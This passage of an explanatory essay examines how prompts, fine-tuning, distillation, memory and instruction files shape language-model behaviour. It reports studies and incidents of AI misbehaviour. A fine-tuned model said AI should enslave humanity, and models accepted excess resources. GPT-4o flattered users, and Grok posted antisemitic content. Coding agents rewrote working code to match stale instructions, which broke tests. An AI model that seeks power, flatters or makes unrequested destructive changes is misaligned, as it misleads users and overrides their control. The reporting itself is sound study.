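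Some of the specific replies people chose were presumably also flattering, so the model learned to be both specific and flattering. By writing "be specific" in a prompt, the user would at least name the quality they want.

### Narrow training with wide effects

Training can also change behaviour unrelated to the training data. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recounts a well-known case in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to say that AI should enslave humanity.

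Kaplan's own experiments, from October 2026, tested how Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, behaved on matters unrelated to medicine after training on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers. One set of test questions offered the model more resources, access or influence than its task needed. It turned down these offers 12 percentage points less often than a copy trained on correct answers to the same medical questions.

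Kaplan then tried the same kind of material as context. The original Qwen received 100 harmful medical exchanges before each question, written as if it had given the answers itself. Its responses to the offers changed by less than one point. It answered 194 new medical questions, none of them harmfully. The examples did have some effect, because on 46 other medical questions it reasoned until it ran out of tokens, which never happened when the examples were correct.

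It would be easy to conclude that bad training corrupts a model and bad context doesn't. The comparison isn't quite fair, since it sets 100 examples against 6,000. The bigger problem is that Kaplan ran the context test only with reasoning switched on, and reasoning turned out to hide the effects of training too:

| Share of harmful answers in the training data | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
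|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | −5 points |
| 50% | −1 point | −15 points |
| 75% | −1 point | −30 points |
| 100% | −12 points | −43 points |

At 75%, the model was badly affected with reasoning off, but a test with reasoning on would have found nothing wrong. Even 256 tokens of reasoning removed most of the change at that level. Kaplan's results don't rule out that harmful examples in the context could also have had an effect with reasoning off.

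Even training on correct medical advice made models refuse fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 19 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan used only 35 such requests and hadn't planned these comparisons in advance, but earlier research had found the same effect. Anyone training a model only on sound advice, even about a harmless subject such as gardening, would still need to check that it refuses harmful requests.

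### Training a prompt's effect into the weights

Companies don't always have to choose between a prompt and training. In context distillation, they train a model to behave without a prompt as it would have behaved with it. In the earlier notation, where *s* is the system prompt, the aim is

p_θ′(y | x) ≈ p_θ(y | s, x)

The original model, with the prompt, acts as the teacher, and a copy without the prompt is the student. The first training stage in *Open Character Training* works the same way, but with a larger model as the teacher. Dherin and colleagues tried the same idea on a small scale when they attempted to replace a context with one fixed change to the weights.

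Training needs a measure of how far apart the two models are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the student's probabilities *p* and the teacher's probabilities *q*, it adds up the following over all possible next tokens:

p × log (p / q)

Suppose the prompt forbids em dashes. After "The tomatoes need water", the student gives an em dash 50% and a comma 50%, while the teacher gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is

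0.5 × log (0.5 / 0.1) + 0.5 × log (0.5 / 0.9) ≈ 0.51

Once training has lowered the student's probability of writing an em dash to 20%, the divergence is only 0.04. It reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

In older versions of the method, the teacher wrote the replies and the student learned to reproduce them. The student then never practised recovering from its own mistakes, because the teacher's replies didn't contain them. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, had the student write the replies instead, and compared its probabilities with the teacher's at every token. If the student used an em dash, it could learn what the teacher would have written next. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) sets out the formulas for the two versions side by side, and they differ only in which model writes the replies. (Ye and colleagues also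 changed the direction of the divergence, so that the student avoids tokens the teacher finds unlikely and doesn't try to cover everything the teacher might write.)

Ye and colleagues distilled two system prompts, one for medical exam questions and one for recognising harmful content. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Task and model | No prompt | Prompt in the context | Older distillation | Student writes the replies |
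|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medicine, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medicine, Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Harmful content, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Harmful content, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Harmful content, Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

In every row, the student did better without the prompt than the original model did with it. This is odd, because the teacher was the student's only source of instruction. A likely reason is that the student practised on 6,400 questions (50 rounds of 128) of the same kind as those in the test, while the prompted model had only its prompt. The results therefore show that distillation works well for a narrow task with plenty of sample questions, but not that a company could distil a long system prompt covering everything a chatbot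 does.

A distilled model can also perform worse when its old prompt is restored. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the original prompt back after distillation in 14 combinations of models and tasks. In eight of them, accuracy fell, and the model often got questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the prompt. This happened because training had adjusted only the model's behaviour without the prompt, and nothing had constrained its behaviour with the prompt present.

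Wang and colleagues also trained the student to give much the same answers with and without the text. This reduced the share of spoiled answers in 12 of the 14 combinations, and by an average of 7 percentage points across all 14. A company that distils a system prompt without this extra training should delete the original prompt.

### Who can use these methods?

The best method in an experiment may not be available to the person who needs it.

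| Method | Who can use it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | Any user of the product | Writing a few sentences |
| System prompt | The company, or a developer building on its model | Text, and the cost of processing it with every request |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | Anyone with suitable data | Rented computing power and some expertise |
| Fine-tuning a closed model | Developers, if the company sells this as a service | Data and a fee |
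| Activation steering and direct weight edits | Whoever runs the model | Access to its internals |
| Distillation in which the student writes the replies | Whoever can train the student | The teacher's probabilities for each token |

Fairly small organisations can fine-tune models. Ibrahim and colleagues trained most of their open models on a server with two graphics processors, and GPT-4o through a service that OpenAI sold to developers. They couldn't see some details of the GPT-4o training, such as the underlying learning rate, which they could only multiply by a number they chose.

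Developers who can fine-tune a model but can't read its probabilities can still use the older kind of distillation, which needs only text. They can generate replies with a long prompt in place, then train the model on those replies without the prompt.

Training a model for one person also requires that person's ratings, but people don't seem to mind giving them. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of methods based on explicit feedback at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits. The gardener with the newsletter might be happy to rate a few hundred drafts, but ChatGPT's custom instructions only accept text.

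## What happens when a company corrects a released model through its system prompt?

Companies often discover a fault only after millions of people have started using a model. They can then edit the system prompt, restore an earlier version of the model, or retrain it. Editing the prompt is the fastest option, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all used it. Enough details are public to compare what their edits achieved with what they had to do afterwards.

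### GPT-4o and flattery

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI traced the fault to training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

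A small change in the balance can be enough, as these made-up scores show:

| Reply | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total if the main reward counts for 70% | Total if it counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

At 70%, training favours the frank reply. At 60%, it favours the flattering one, although neither reply has changed.

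OpenAI's pre-release tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. Its Model Spec already had an entire section on how the model shouldn't be sycophantic, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025).

Late on April 27, 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) compares leaked copies of the old and new versions. In the old prompt, OpenAI asked the model to "match the user's vibe". In the new one, it asked the model to be warm and honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

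OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" line hadn't caused the problem, though it had seemed the obvious cause and an OpenAI employee had blamed the original system message. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. The new wording was a temporary workaround. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI says it changed the prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", but it has published no measurements. The new prompt was the only remedy for about a day, and even a very effective prompt might not have been enough. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If each of them had one conversation a week that called for disagreement, and a prompt cut the rate of flattery from 20% to 2%, 10 million people a week would still have been flattered.

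The rollback removed the cause but presumably also the update's intended improvements, such as fresher data. For the longer term, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to refine both its training and its system prompts. It also decided to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat personality problems as a reason to block it.

Flattery has not disappeared since. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, from September 2026, reports that users find recent versions of ChatGPT less agreeable than GPT-4o, but that people on Reddit disagree about whether the problem has improved. User impressions can't settle this, because subtle flattery is harder to notice. In the tests on personal conflicts described earlier, 41% of GPT 5.1's replies were sycophantic even when the model had no information about the user.

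### Grok and a few lines of text

Training caused the fault in GPT-4o, and a system prompt reduced it. In July 2025, a change to the system prompt triggered a much worse failure in Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

Over the weekend of July 5, 2025, xAI added an instruction to Grok's published system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. The company removed the instruction on July 8, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). By then Grok had praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames and called itself MechaHitler.

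xAI's own explanation involved different text. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its statement that an update at about 11 pm on July 7 had brought back a set of outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran what it called ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt to see whether the bad output stops. It blamed three instructions:

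- Grok should tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and reflect them in its reply.
- Grok should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

xAI found that telling Grok to reflect a post's tone led it to stay consistent with earlier posts in a thread when it should have refused to join in. The instruction sounds harmless, and OpenAI had given GPT-4o a very similar one, but posts on X can contain hate speech.

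xAI disabled Grok temporarily, removed the outdated instructions, restructured the system and published the new prompt. But a prompt can't be the whole explanation. The software developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, objected that other models can't be pushed into Nazism by adjusting a system prompt.

xAI and Bicking can both be right. In the earlier account of a model as a mixture of good and bad behaviour, text in the context multiplies the odds of the bad behaviour. Suppose that the three instructions multiplied the odds of an extreme reply by 10,000. A model that started at one in ten million would then produce such a reply about once in a thousand posts, which people on X would soon notice. A model that started at one in ten billion would do so only once in a million. Ablation can show that a line was necessary for the failure in Grok, but not that the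 same line would cause it in another model.

On July 12 Musk wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both MechaHitler and answers that were too left-wing for him. He said several hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem, and he blamed "too much garbage" in the foundation model, which is the model a company trains on a large body of text before adapting it to a product. He added that xAI's next foundation model, version 7, should be much better (Maginative, 2025). These remarks are weak evidence on their own, because he was promoting a future product and gave no test results.

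### How far did xAI's prompts move Grok's politics?

Better evidence comes from a New York Times test, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from a survey by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, using each of the system prompts that xAI had given it at different times. If the underlying model was the same each time, any consistent change in the answers came from the prompt.

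One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May prompt, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. With the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

By July 11, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times, as quoted by FlowingData (2025). Of the 41 answers, at least 21 moved in the direction Musk wanted and about 14 moved the other way. The prompts changed Grok's answers, but xAI had poor control over the direction. This partly supports Musk's complaint, though it doesn't show that "garbage" in the training data was the reason.

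Grok 4, released the same week, had two further faults, and xAI dealt with both by changing the prompt. When people asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. When they asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said. The Decoder reported that the system prompt didn't tell it to do this. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, so it looked for its company's or Musk's.

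xAI added the line "Responses must stem from your independent analysis", and excluded the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI and earlier versions of Grok. For the surname problem, it told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. It later added the words "even when asked", presumably because Grok still searched when users told it to.

### What Anthropic's old prompts record

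Anthropic publishes dated versions of Claude's system prompts, so anyone can check which corrections last. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) compares the prompts to warning signs, which usually exist because somebody once did what they forbid, so a prompt can often be read as a list of what the model did before Anthropic told it not to.

Anthropic removes some lines from its system prompts when a new model behaves correctly without them. The prompt for Claude 3.7 asked for less hackneyed imagery in poems and for step-by-step counting of letters. Anthropic left both requests out of the prompt for Claude 4, and Breunig (2025) infers that training had made them unnecessary. The reason is clearer for a line in the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 that named Donald Trump as the current president. Without that line, the model would deny that he was. Anthropic dropped it for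 Opus 4.7, which was trained on more recent data.

Companies add other lines because a problem arises too late to fix in training. Claude 4 came out about a month after the GPT-4o episode, and its system prompt had a new instruction never to begin a reply by praising the user's question or idea. Breunig suggests that Anthropic had no time to train against this. The November 2026 prompt for Opus 5 doesn't include the instruction. Training may have dealt with the habit by then, but Anthropic hasn't said why it removed the line, and the removal doesn't prove that Opus 5 never praises a question.

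A habit can also come back. In the Opus 4.6 prompt, Anthropic told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, noticed that this rule had gone, "presumably because the new model no longer misbehaves in the same way". It was back within months:

| Prompt | Date in 2026 | Rule against "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" |
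|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 | April | No |
| Fable 5 | June | No |
| Opus 5 | July | Yes, with a reason |
| Fable 5.1 | By early September | Yes, with a reason |
| Opus 5 | November | Yes, with a reason |

Anthropic now justifies the rule by saying that these words make Claude sound disingenuous. If Willison's guess about Opus 4.7 is right, a later round of training brought the habit back, since each new model gets its own training. But Anthropic may instead have dropped the rule too early and restored it after complaints. The rule against describing actions between asterisks, which Anthropic dropped at the same time, isn't in the Opus 5 prompt.

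Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains three versions of the model's system prompt. The first, from July 24, has no rule about em dashes. On October 30, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Opus 5 prompt against "mannered devices", including asides between em dashes, "not X, but Y" and stock phrases such as "worth noting". By then it had already released Opus 5.5, which hardly used em dashes by default.

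The paragraph may not work perfectly, because Anthropic itself uses em dashes for asides elsewhere in the same prompt, and a model can pick up habits from any text in its context. Anthropic has published no before-and-after figures.

Some of these corrections concern safety rather than style. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one underlying model from June 2026, it found that they responded worse than earlier models to some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that they also had room to improve on child safety. Anthropic reported that updates to the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat product, had "largely dealt with" these problems. But it doesn't apply those updates to its API, the service through which other companies build Claude into their products. A developer who used Fable 5 through the API would still have had these weaknesses unless they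 wrote similar instructions.

### Why companies edit the prompt first

A prompt edit can go live within hours. OpenAI needed about a day just to restore a model it already had, and training a new one takes longer. An edit also costs little, and the company can delete it if it does harm.

Sometimes the pressure to correct a model comes from outside the company. In early September 2026, Anthropic added a long section to the Fable 5.1 prompt that forbids Claude to reproduce song lyrics. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noted that the change came within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over lyrics in its training data, and doubted that this was a coincidence. The new text would not affect a claim about past training, but it could immediately reduce the number of lyrics in Claude's replies.

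A company can change a system prompt so quickly that it's easy to skip the checks. In February 2025 an xAI employee told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", without asking anyone at the company to confirm the change. In May another unauthorised edit led Grok to make false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI reversed both edits quickly, but people had already read Grok's answers. Testing prompt edits as thoroughly as new models would prevent some of these failures, but it would also make corrections slower.

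### Can a prompt show how a model behaves?

Regulators have started to treat system prompts as something they can inspect. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) examines two examples, a US executive order on "woke AI" in the federal government and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Prompts appeal to regulators because an official can read one in an afternoon, unlike a model's billions of weights.

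Published prompts have helped outsiders catch at least one bad decision. Users found the February line about Musk and Trump because xAI kept Grok's prompts open, and the company withdrew it as soon as they pointed it out. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, told critics this meant the system was working as it should. Old versions of a prompt also show when a company changed its mind, and can reveal a gap between its promises and its instructions.

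A model's reply can closely match an example in its system prompt. In one example in the Fable 5.1 prompt, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a running blue hedgehog. Claude is supposed to decline to draw Sonic, a video game character, and offer a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent Claude the parent's request, Claude offered the axolotl in nearly the same words as the example. This was a very easy test, because the prompt already contained both the request and the answer.

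But the published text is often incomplete. The "not afraid to offend" line that xAI blamed in July wasn't in the history of its published prompts. Willison had first suspected the published line about politically incorrect claims. According to The Decoder, xAI on July 15 restored a prompt that allowed such claims, so it evidently didn't consider that permission the main problem. Anthropic's published prompts leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools, and Willison got a reply from Fable 5.1 describing rules for ending abusive conversations that its published prompt doesn't contain.

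Even a complete system prompt wouldn't show what training has done to a model. Grok 4's prompt didn't instruct it to look up Musk's opinions, and the leaked GPT-4o prompts didn't mention the new reward that OpenAI later blamed for the model's behaviour. Someone who judged GPT-4o only by its prompt would have wrongly blamed a suspicious line about vibes.

*Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) warns that regulators who approve prompts would be certifying a company's intentions, not its model's performance. A company could write the prompt regulators expect and fine-tune the model to behave differently. Words such as "truth-seeking" are also open to interpretation. One regulator might expect the model to cite its sources, and another might expect it to present both sides of a dispute.

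Regulators can't assume from its wording alone that an instruction in a system prompt will work. In their review of 287 papers from 2022 to 2025, Neumann and colleagues found contradictory claims about what system prompts can do. Some studies reported that explicit values made unsafe replies rarer, while others found models unsafe despite explicit safety instructions. The studies used different models and tasks, so the contradictions don't show that prompts never work.

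Neumann and colleagues want companies to record each version of a prompt, the reason for the change, and tests of its effect in different contexts and languages. The tests should also look for needless refusals, and companies should repeat them after every update. Outsiders can do some of this if they have the prompt and access to the model. The Times had xAI's old prompts to run, so it could measure the effect of the company's edits with 41 questions.

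## How much work does it take to keep instructions working?

A company can assign staff to test its system prompt and record each version. The gardener with the newsletter has to do a smaller version of that job alone, even for one rule such as the ban on em dashes:

1. Notice that the drafts contain too many em dashes.
2. Write a rule against them.
3. Try it on enough drafts to see whether it works.
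4. Repeat it when ChatGPT stops following it.
5. Check now and then that it still works.
6. Delete any rule or memory that has gone out of date.
7. Start again when OpenAI replaces the model.

Programmers go through the same steps with coding agents, which are models that read, edit and run a project's code. The programmers write instruction files, which the agent software adds to the context at the start of every session. They tend to save every version of a project's files, so researchers can see how often anyone updates the instructions.

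### Noticing the fault

A gradual change in a chatbot's manner is harder to notice than an em dash. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 246 people read a chatbot's system prompt and predict how strongly the chatbot would show six traits, including empathy and sycophancy. The participants then talked to it for ten minutes and rated the traits again. The researchers compared these ratings with scores they calculated from the model's internal signals, using directions like those in activation steering.

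On a scale from −1 to 1, people's predictions for an ordinary assistant were off by 0.57 on average, and their ratings after the conversation were off by 0.64. For a chatbot told to play any character the user liked, the error rose from 0.63 to 0.69. In a second session, participants who saw a display of the scores gave modestly more accurate ratings than those who didn't. People without the display ended the study more confident that they could predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, but were no better at predicting it than before.

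The scores are a questionable measure of visible faults. One participant found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy, although its internal score was negative on every turn. Karny and colleagues count this as a large error, but a user who wanted kind replies had apparently received them. The researchers checked the scores against system prompts written to produce a given level of each trait, not against people's opinions of the replies. They also used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The study is therefore better evidence that people misjudge what is happening inside a model than that they overlook changes in its writing.

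Sycophancy may be the hardest fault to notice by reading, because a reply that agrees with the reader doesn't look wrong to them. The gardener could test for it by occasionally making a claim they know is false, such as that tomatoes grow best in deep shade, and seeing whether ChatGPT objects.

### Putting it into words

Many people who are annoyed by a model's behaviour find it hard to write an instruction to correct it. In a survey by Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), *Who Controls the Conversation?*, one participant didn't always know what to type for a system prompt and wanted to see examples. Another didn't want "to act as a developer for the AI", because they couldn't tell how their changes would affect its answers.

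The user could ask a model to write the instructions instead. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*. They had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, draft instruction files for software projects, and compared 278 parts of the drafts with what the developers had written. The drafts fully preserved the developers' meaning in 19.4% of cases, partly preserved it in 61.2%, and left the instruction out in the other 19.4%. The partial matches often had the right general purpose but lacked particular conditions or requirements. A newer model would probably write better drafts, but it still couldn't supply a preference nobody had told it about.

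### Testing the wording

The obvious way for the gardener to test a rule is to ask ChatGPT for a draft and see whether it follows the rule. This works well if the rule makes a big difference. If nearly every draft used to contain em dashes and hardly any do now, two or three drafts are enough to see the change.

Comparing two decent wordings takes far more work. Suppose ChatGPT follows a rule in 80% of drafts with one wording and 90% with another, and the gardener tries each once. There is a 74% chance that both drafts follow the rule or both break it, so the gardener can't learn which wording is better. There is also an 8% chance that the worse wording succeeds and the better one fails. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the gardener would need about 200 drafts with each wording. A company can run that test overnight, but it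 is too much work for a newsletter.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, describe a similar problem in tests of model updates. In an earlier study of small open models, researchers who looked at only one reply per question missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed and wrongly saw a change in 25% of those on which it hadn't. Users who share wording tips based on a single good reply probably make both mistakes often.

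### When the model obeys and the results don't improve

A model can follow an instruction perfectly without doing the job any better. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* by giving four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written an instruction file, and 300 tasks from popular projects that had none. An agent succeeded if its code passed automated tests.

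When the agents wrote their own instruction files, the success rate fell by 0.5% and the cost rose by 20% on the popular projects. On the others, the success rate fell by 2% and the cost rose by 23%. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4%. None of these changes in success rate was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average cost of a task in the smaller set rose from $1.15 without a file to $1.30 with the developers' file.

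The files did affect the agents' behaviour. When a file mentioned uv, a programming tool, the agents used it an average of 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. But general descriptions of a project, which companies recommend including, didn't help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

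A smaller study from July 2026 had a similar result. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 288 times on 17 tasks and found that context files had no measurable effect on correctness, though a difference of up to 10 or 15 percentage points remained possible. Most failures happened because the agents designed or connected the code badly, which no fact about the project would have fixed.

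Instruction files can still be useful. The automatic tests checked whether the code worked, but a team may also want code in its own style, and the agents did follow such requests. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements that an agent couldn't find elsewhere in the project. The gardener could likewise delete lines from their custom instructions such as "write helpful, accurate newsletters", which ChatGPT would try to do anyway.

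### Repeating the instruction

The clearest account of what people retype comes from a very small study. Wani (2026), in *RecalibrateGPT*, surveyed 12 heavy users of AI, who supplied 96 examples of corrections they had retyped. Wani sorted their complaints into four kinds of fatigue:

- retyping the same requirements
- searching long replies for the useful part
- being unable to decide between options
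- struggling to keep the conversation on its original goal

One participant wrote, "I kept retyping the same constraints because the answer drifted". The examples show what these people retype, but not how often they do it or how common the problem is among ordinary users. Only one person sorted the answers, and all 12 participants used AI at least five days a week.

Wani also designed a tool that replaces some of the retyping with buttons, such as one that steers a reply back to the user's original goal. The same 12 people rated their workload at 2.7 out of 7 with the tool and 5.4 with a standard chat. However, they compared prepared screens of a made-up medical conversation, so the result doesn't show that the buttons would save them work in their own conversations.

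Users have to repeat an instruction when a product has nowhere to store it. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 11 blind people using Be My AI, an app that describes photos and answers questions about them. The researchers taught them ways to direct it, such as telling it to mention only the soup box they were looking for. But the app couldn't keep a preference for the next conversation, so a user who always wanted short descriptions had to ask for them again in each one.

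Across 418 interactions, the app's replies were typically more than ten times as long as what participants typed or said. Conversations had a median of three turns, but one ran to 21. Some of the longer conversations had other causes, such as retaking a badly aimed photo. Even so, a preference for shorter replies matters more to someone who has to listen to each reply than to someone who can skim.

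### Does memory save work?

Memory is supposed to remove this repetition. *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 simulated users, each with three preferences about how the model should help, such as ending a reply with the main points. The users worked through 20 problems in separate sessions for each of five subjects. Whenever the model violated a preference, the user corrected it instead of making progress. After each session, the model wrote notes about the user's preferences for next time.

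| Model | Corrections per session, without memory | With memory | Problems solved, without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.98 | 1.96 | 41.8% | 46.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.00 | 2.65 | 42.4% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.63 | 2.11 | 34.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.67 | 2.62 | 36.2% | 35.2% |

With the largest model, memory cut total corrections over 20 sessions from about 60 to 39, but a user with three preferences still had to make almost two per session. Better notes might not have helped much, because the models did about equally well when the researchers gave them the user's exact preferences. The remaining corrections apparently came mostly from models failing to follow user preferences they already had. With Qwen, memory barely reduced corrections until the researchers trained the model to write better notes, which brought the number down to 2.01.

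Mehri and colleagues also ran a study with 19 real people, who each completed three sessions with and without memory. By the third session, the median conversation about coding took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. But participants found that learned preferences worked less well than ones they restated in the conversation. Memory was also less useful when the sessions covered different kinds of task.

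The benchmark measures how much work memory saves users, but not the work of maintaining it. The simulated users never changed their minds, so their notes couldn't go out of date, and nobody had to read or delete them. If each correction takes 15 seconds, memory saved the users of the largest model about five minutes over 20 sessions. The gardener could easily spend that long reading ChatGPT's summary of what it remembers and correcting one mistake.

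How much checking a memory needs probably depends on what it contains. Tastes can be stable, and in *PRISM-X*, 92% of participants still held their stated preferences after about 22 months. Circumstances change faster, as with the teacher who moved from third to fifth grade, so it makes sense for a user with little time to check entries about circumstances first.

### What happens when nobody updates the instructions?

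Programmers often leave their instruction files unedited for a long time. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company projects in which 73.8% of these files had never changed since they were first saved. Another survey found that 23.0% of 356 public projects had instruction files that referred to deleted code. The second figure is better evidence of neglect, because a file can go unedited for a year and still be accurate.

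*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) summarises research in which the instruction files for Claude's coding agent tended to accumulate rules over time, a pattern the researcher called "catastrophic remembering". Writing down the reason for each rule made the rule easier to remove later and helped the model follow it. If the gardener notes that "keep it under 300 words" was for an email service with a length limit, they will know to delete the rule when they change services.

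To test the effect of outdated rules, Xu and Wu built 40 small software projects in which the instruction file contradicted the existing code. For example, the file might require "print" commands for reporting messages, although all the code had since moved to a logging system. They asked Claude Code and Codex, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, to add a feature.

The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex rarely mentioned it, and in 20 of its 80 runs it rewrote working code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. The agents probably favoured the file because the software presents it to the model as instructions, while the code arrives as tool output, which models learn to give less authority.

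One added sentence told the agents to follow the existing code when the documentation disagreed with it, and to list any inconsistencies they found. This raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%, and every test passed. The agents also reported conflicts in all 160 runs, so the programmer did not have to look for them.

The same sentence could do harm when the file is newer than the code. In all 40 projects, the file was out of date and the code was right, but a team adopting a new convention may well write the rule first and change the code later. An agent with the added sentence would then keep using the old convention. The request to report conflicts is useful in both situations because it lets a person decide which source is current. The gardener could similarly ask ChatGPT to point out when a request contradicts its memory, though this experiment didn't test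 chatbots.

Instructions are harder to maintain when they exist in several places. Shanto and colleagues found that 42.2% of the more popular projects with an instruction file had files in two or more formats, because different agents use different ones. Of the 386 pairs of matching sections they compared, 16.1% gave different guidance. In one project, an agent would check formatting with either of two competing tools, depending on which file it received. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Claude has the same problem, because correcting a rule in one product doesn't change it in the other.

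### Starting again after a model update

Developers were already complaining about model updates in 2023. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) described how companies changed their models without telling the developers who relied on them. In a case study on detecting toxic comments, such changes could make a prompt perform worse. The researchers recommended regression testing, which means rerunning a saved set of examples after every change.

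Updates still break prompts. In a study of OpenAI's recent models, Xu and Wu ran 300 prompts with precise instructions 50 times each on every model. They counted a prompt as better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

| Upgrade | Average success | Prompts that got better | Prompts that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
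| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Up 1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Down 3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Even the upgrade that improved the average made one prompt in twelve reliably worse. If each of a developer's ten prompts has an independent 13.3% chance of getting worse, the chance that at least one does is 76% (1 − 0.867¹⁰).

This probably overstates the risk for everyday instructions, because Xu and Wu chose a test on which the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. A model's behaviour is less likely to change on a rule it always follows. Nearly all of the 3.9-point drop also disappeared when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A person might never notice such differences, but software that expects an exact format could stop working.

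Companies with many prompts have to plan for the work of moving them to new models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a business with over a dozen AI products that has had to change models roughly every 12 months. Its staff have to adapt the prompts as well as choose the model, because a prompt written for the old model can make a good new model look bad. At another company, Tursio, the first move took a couple of months, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025). Tursio later cut this to a couple of weeks by keeping a set of test tasks and rewriting only the prompts that failed.

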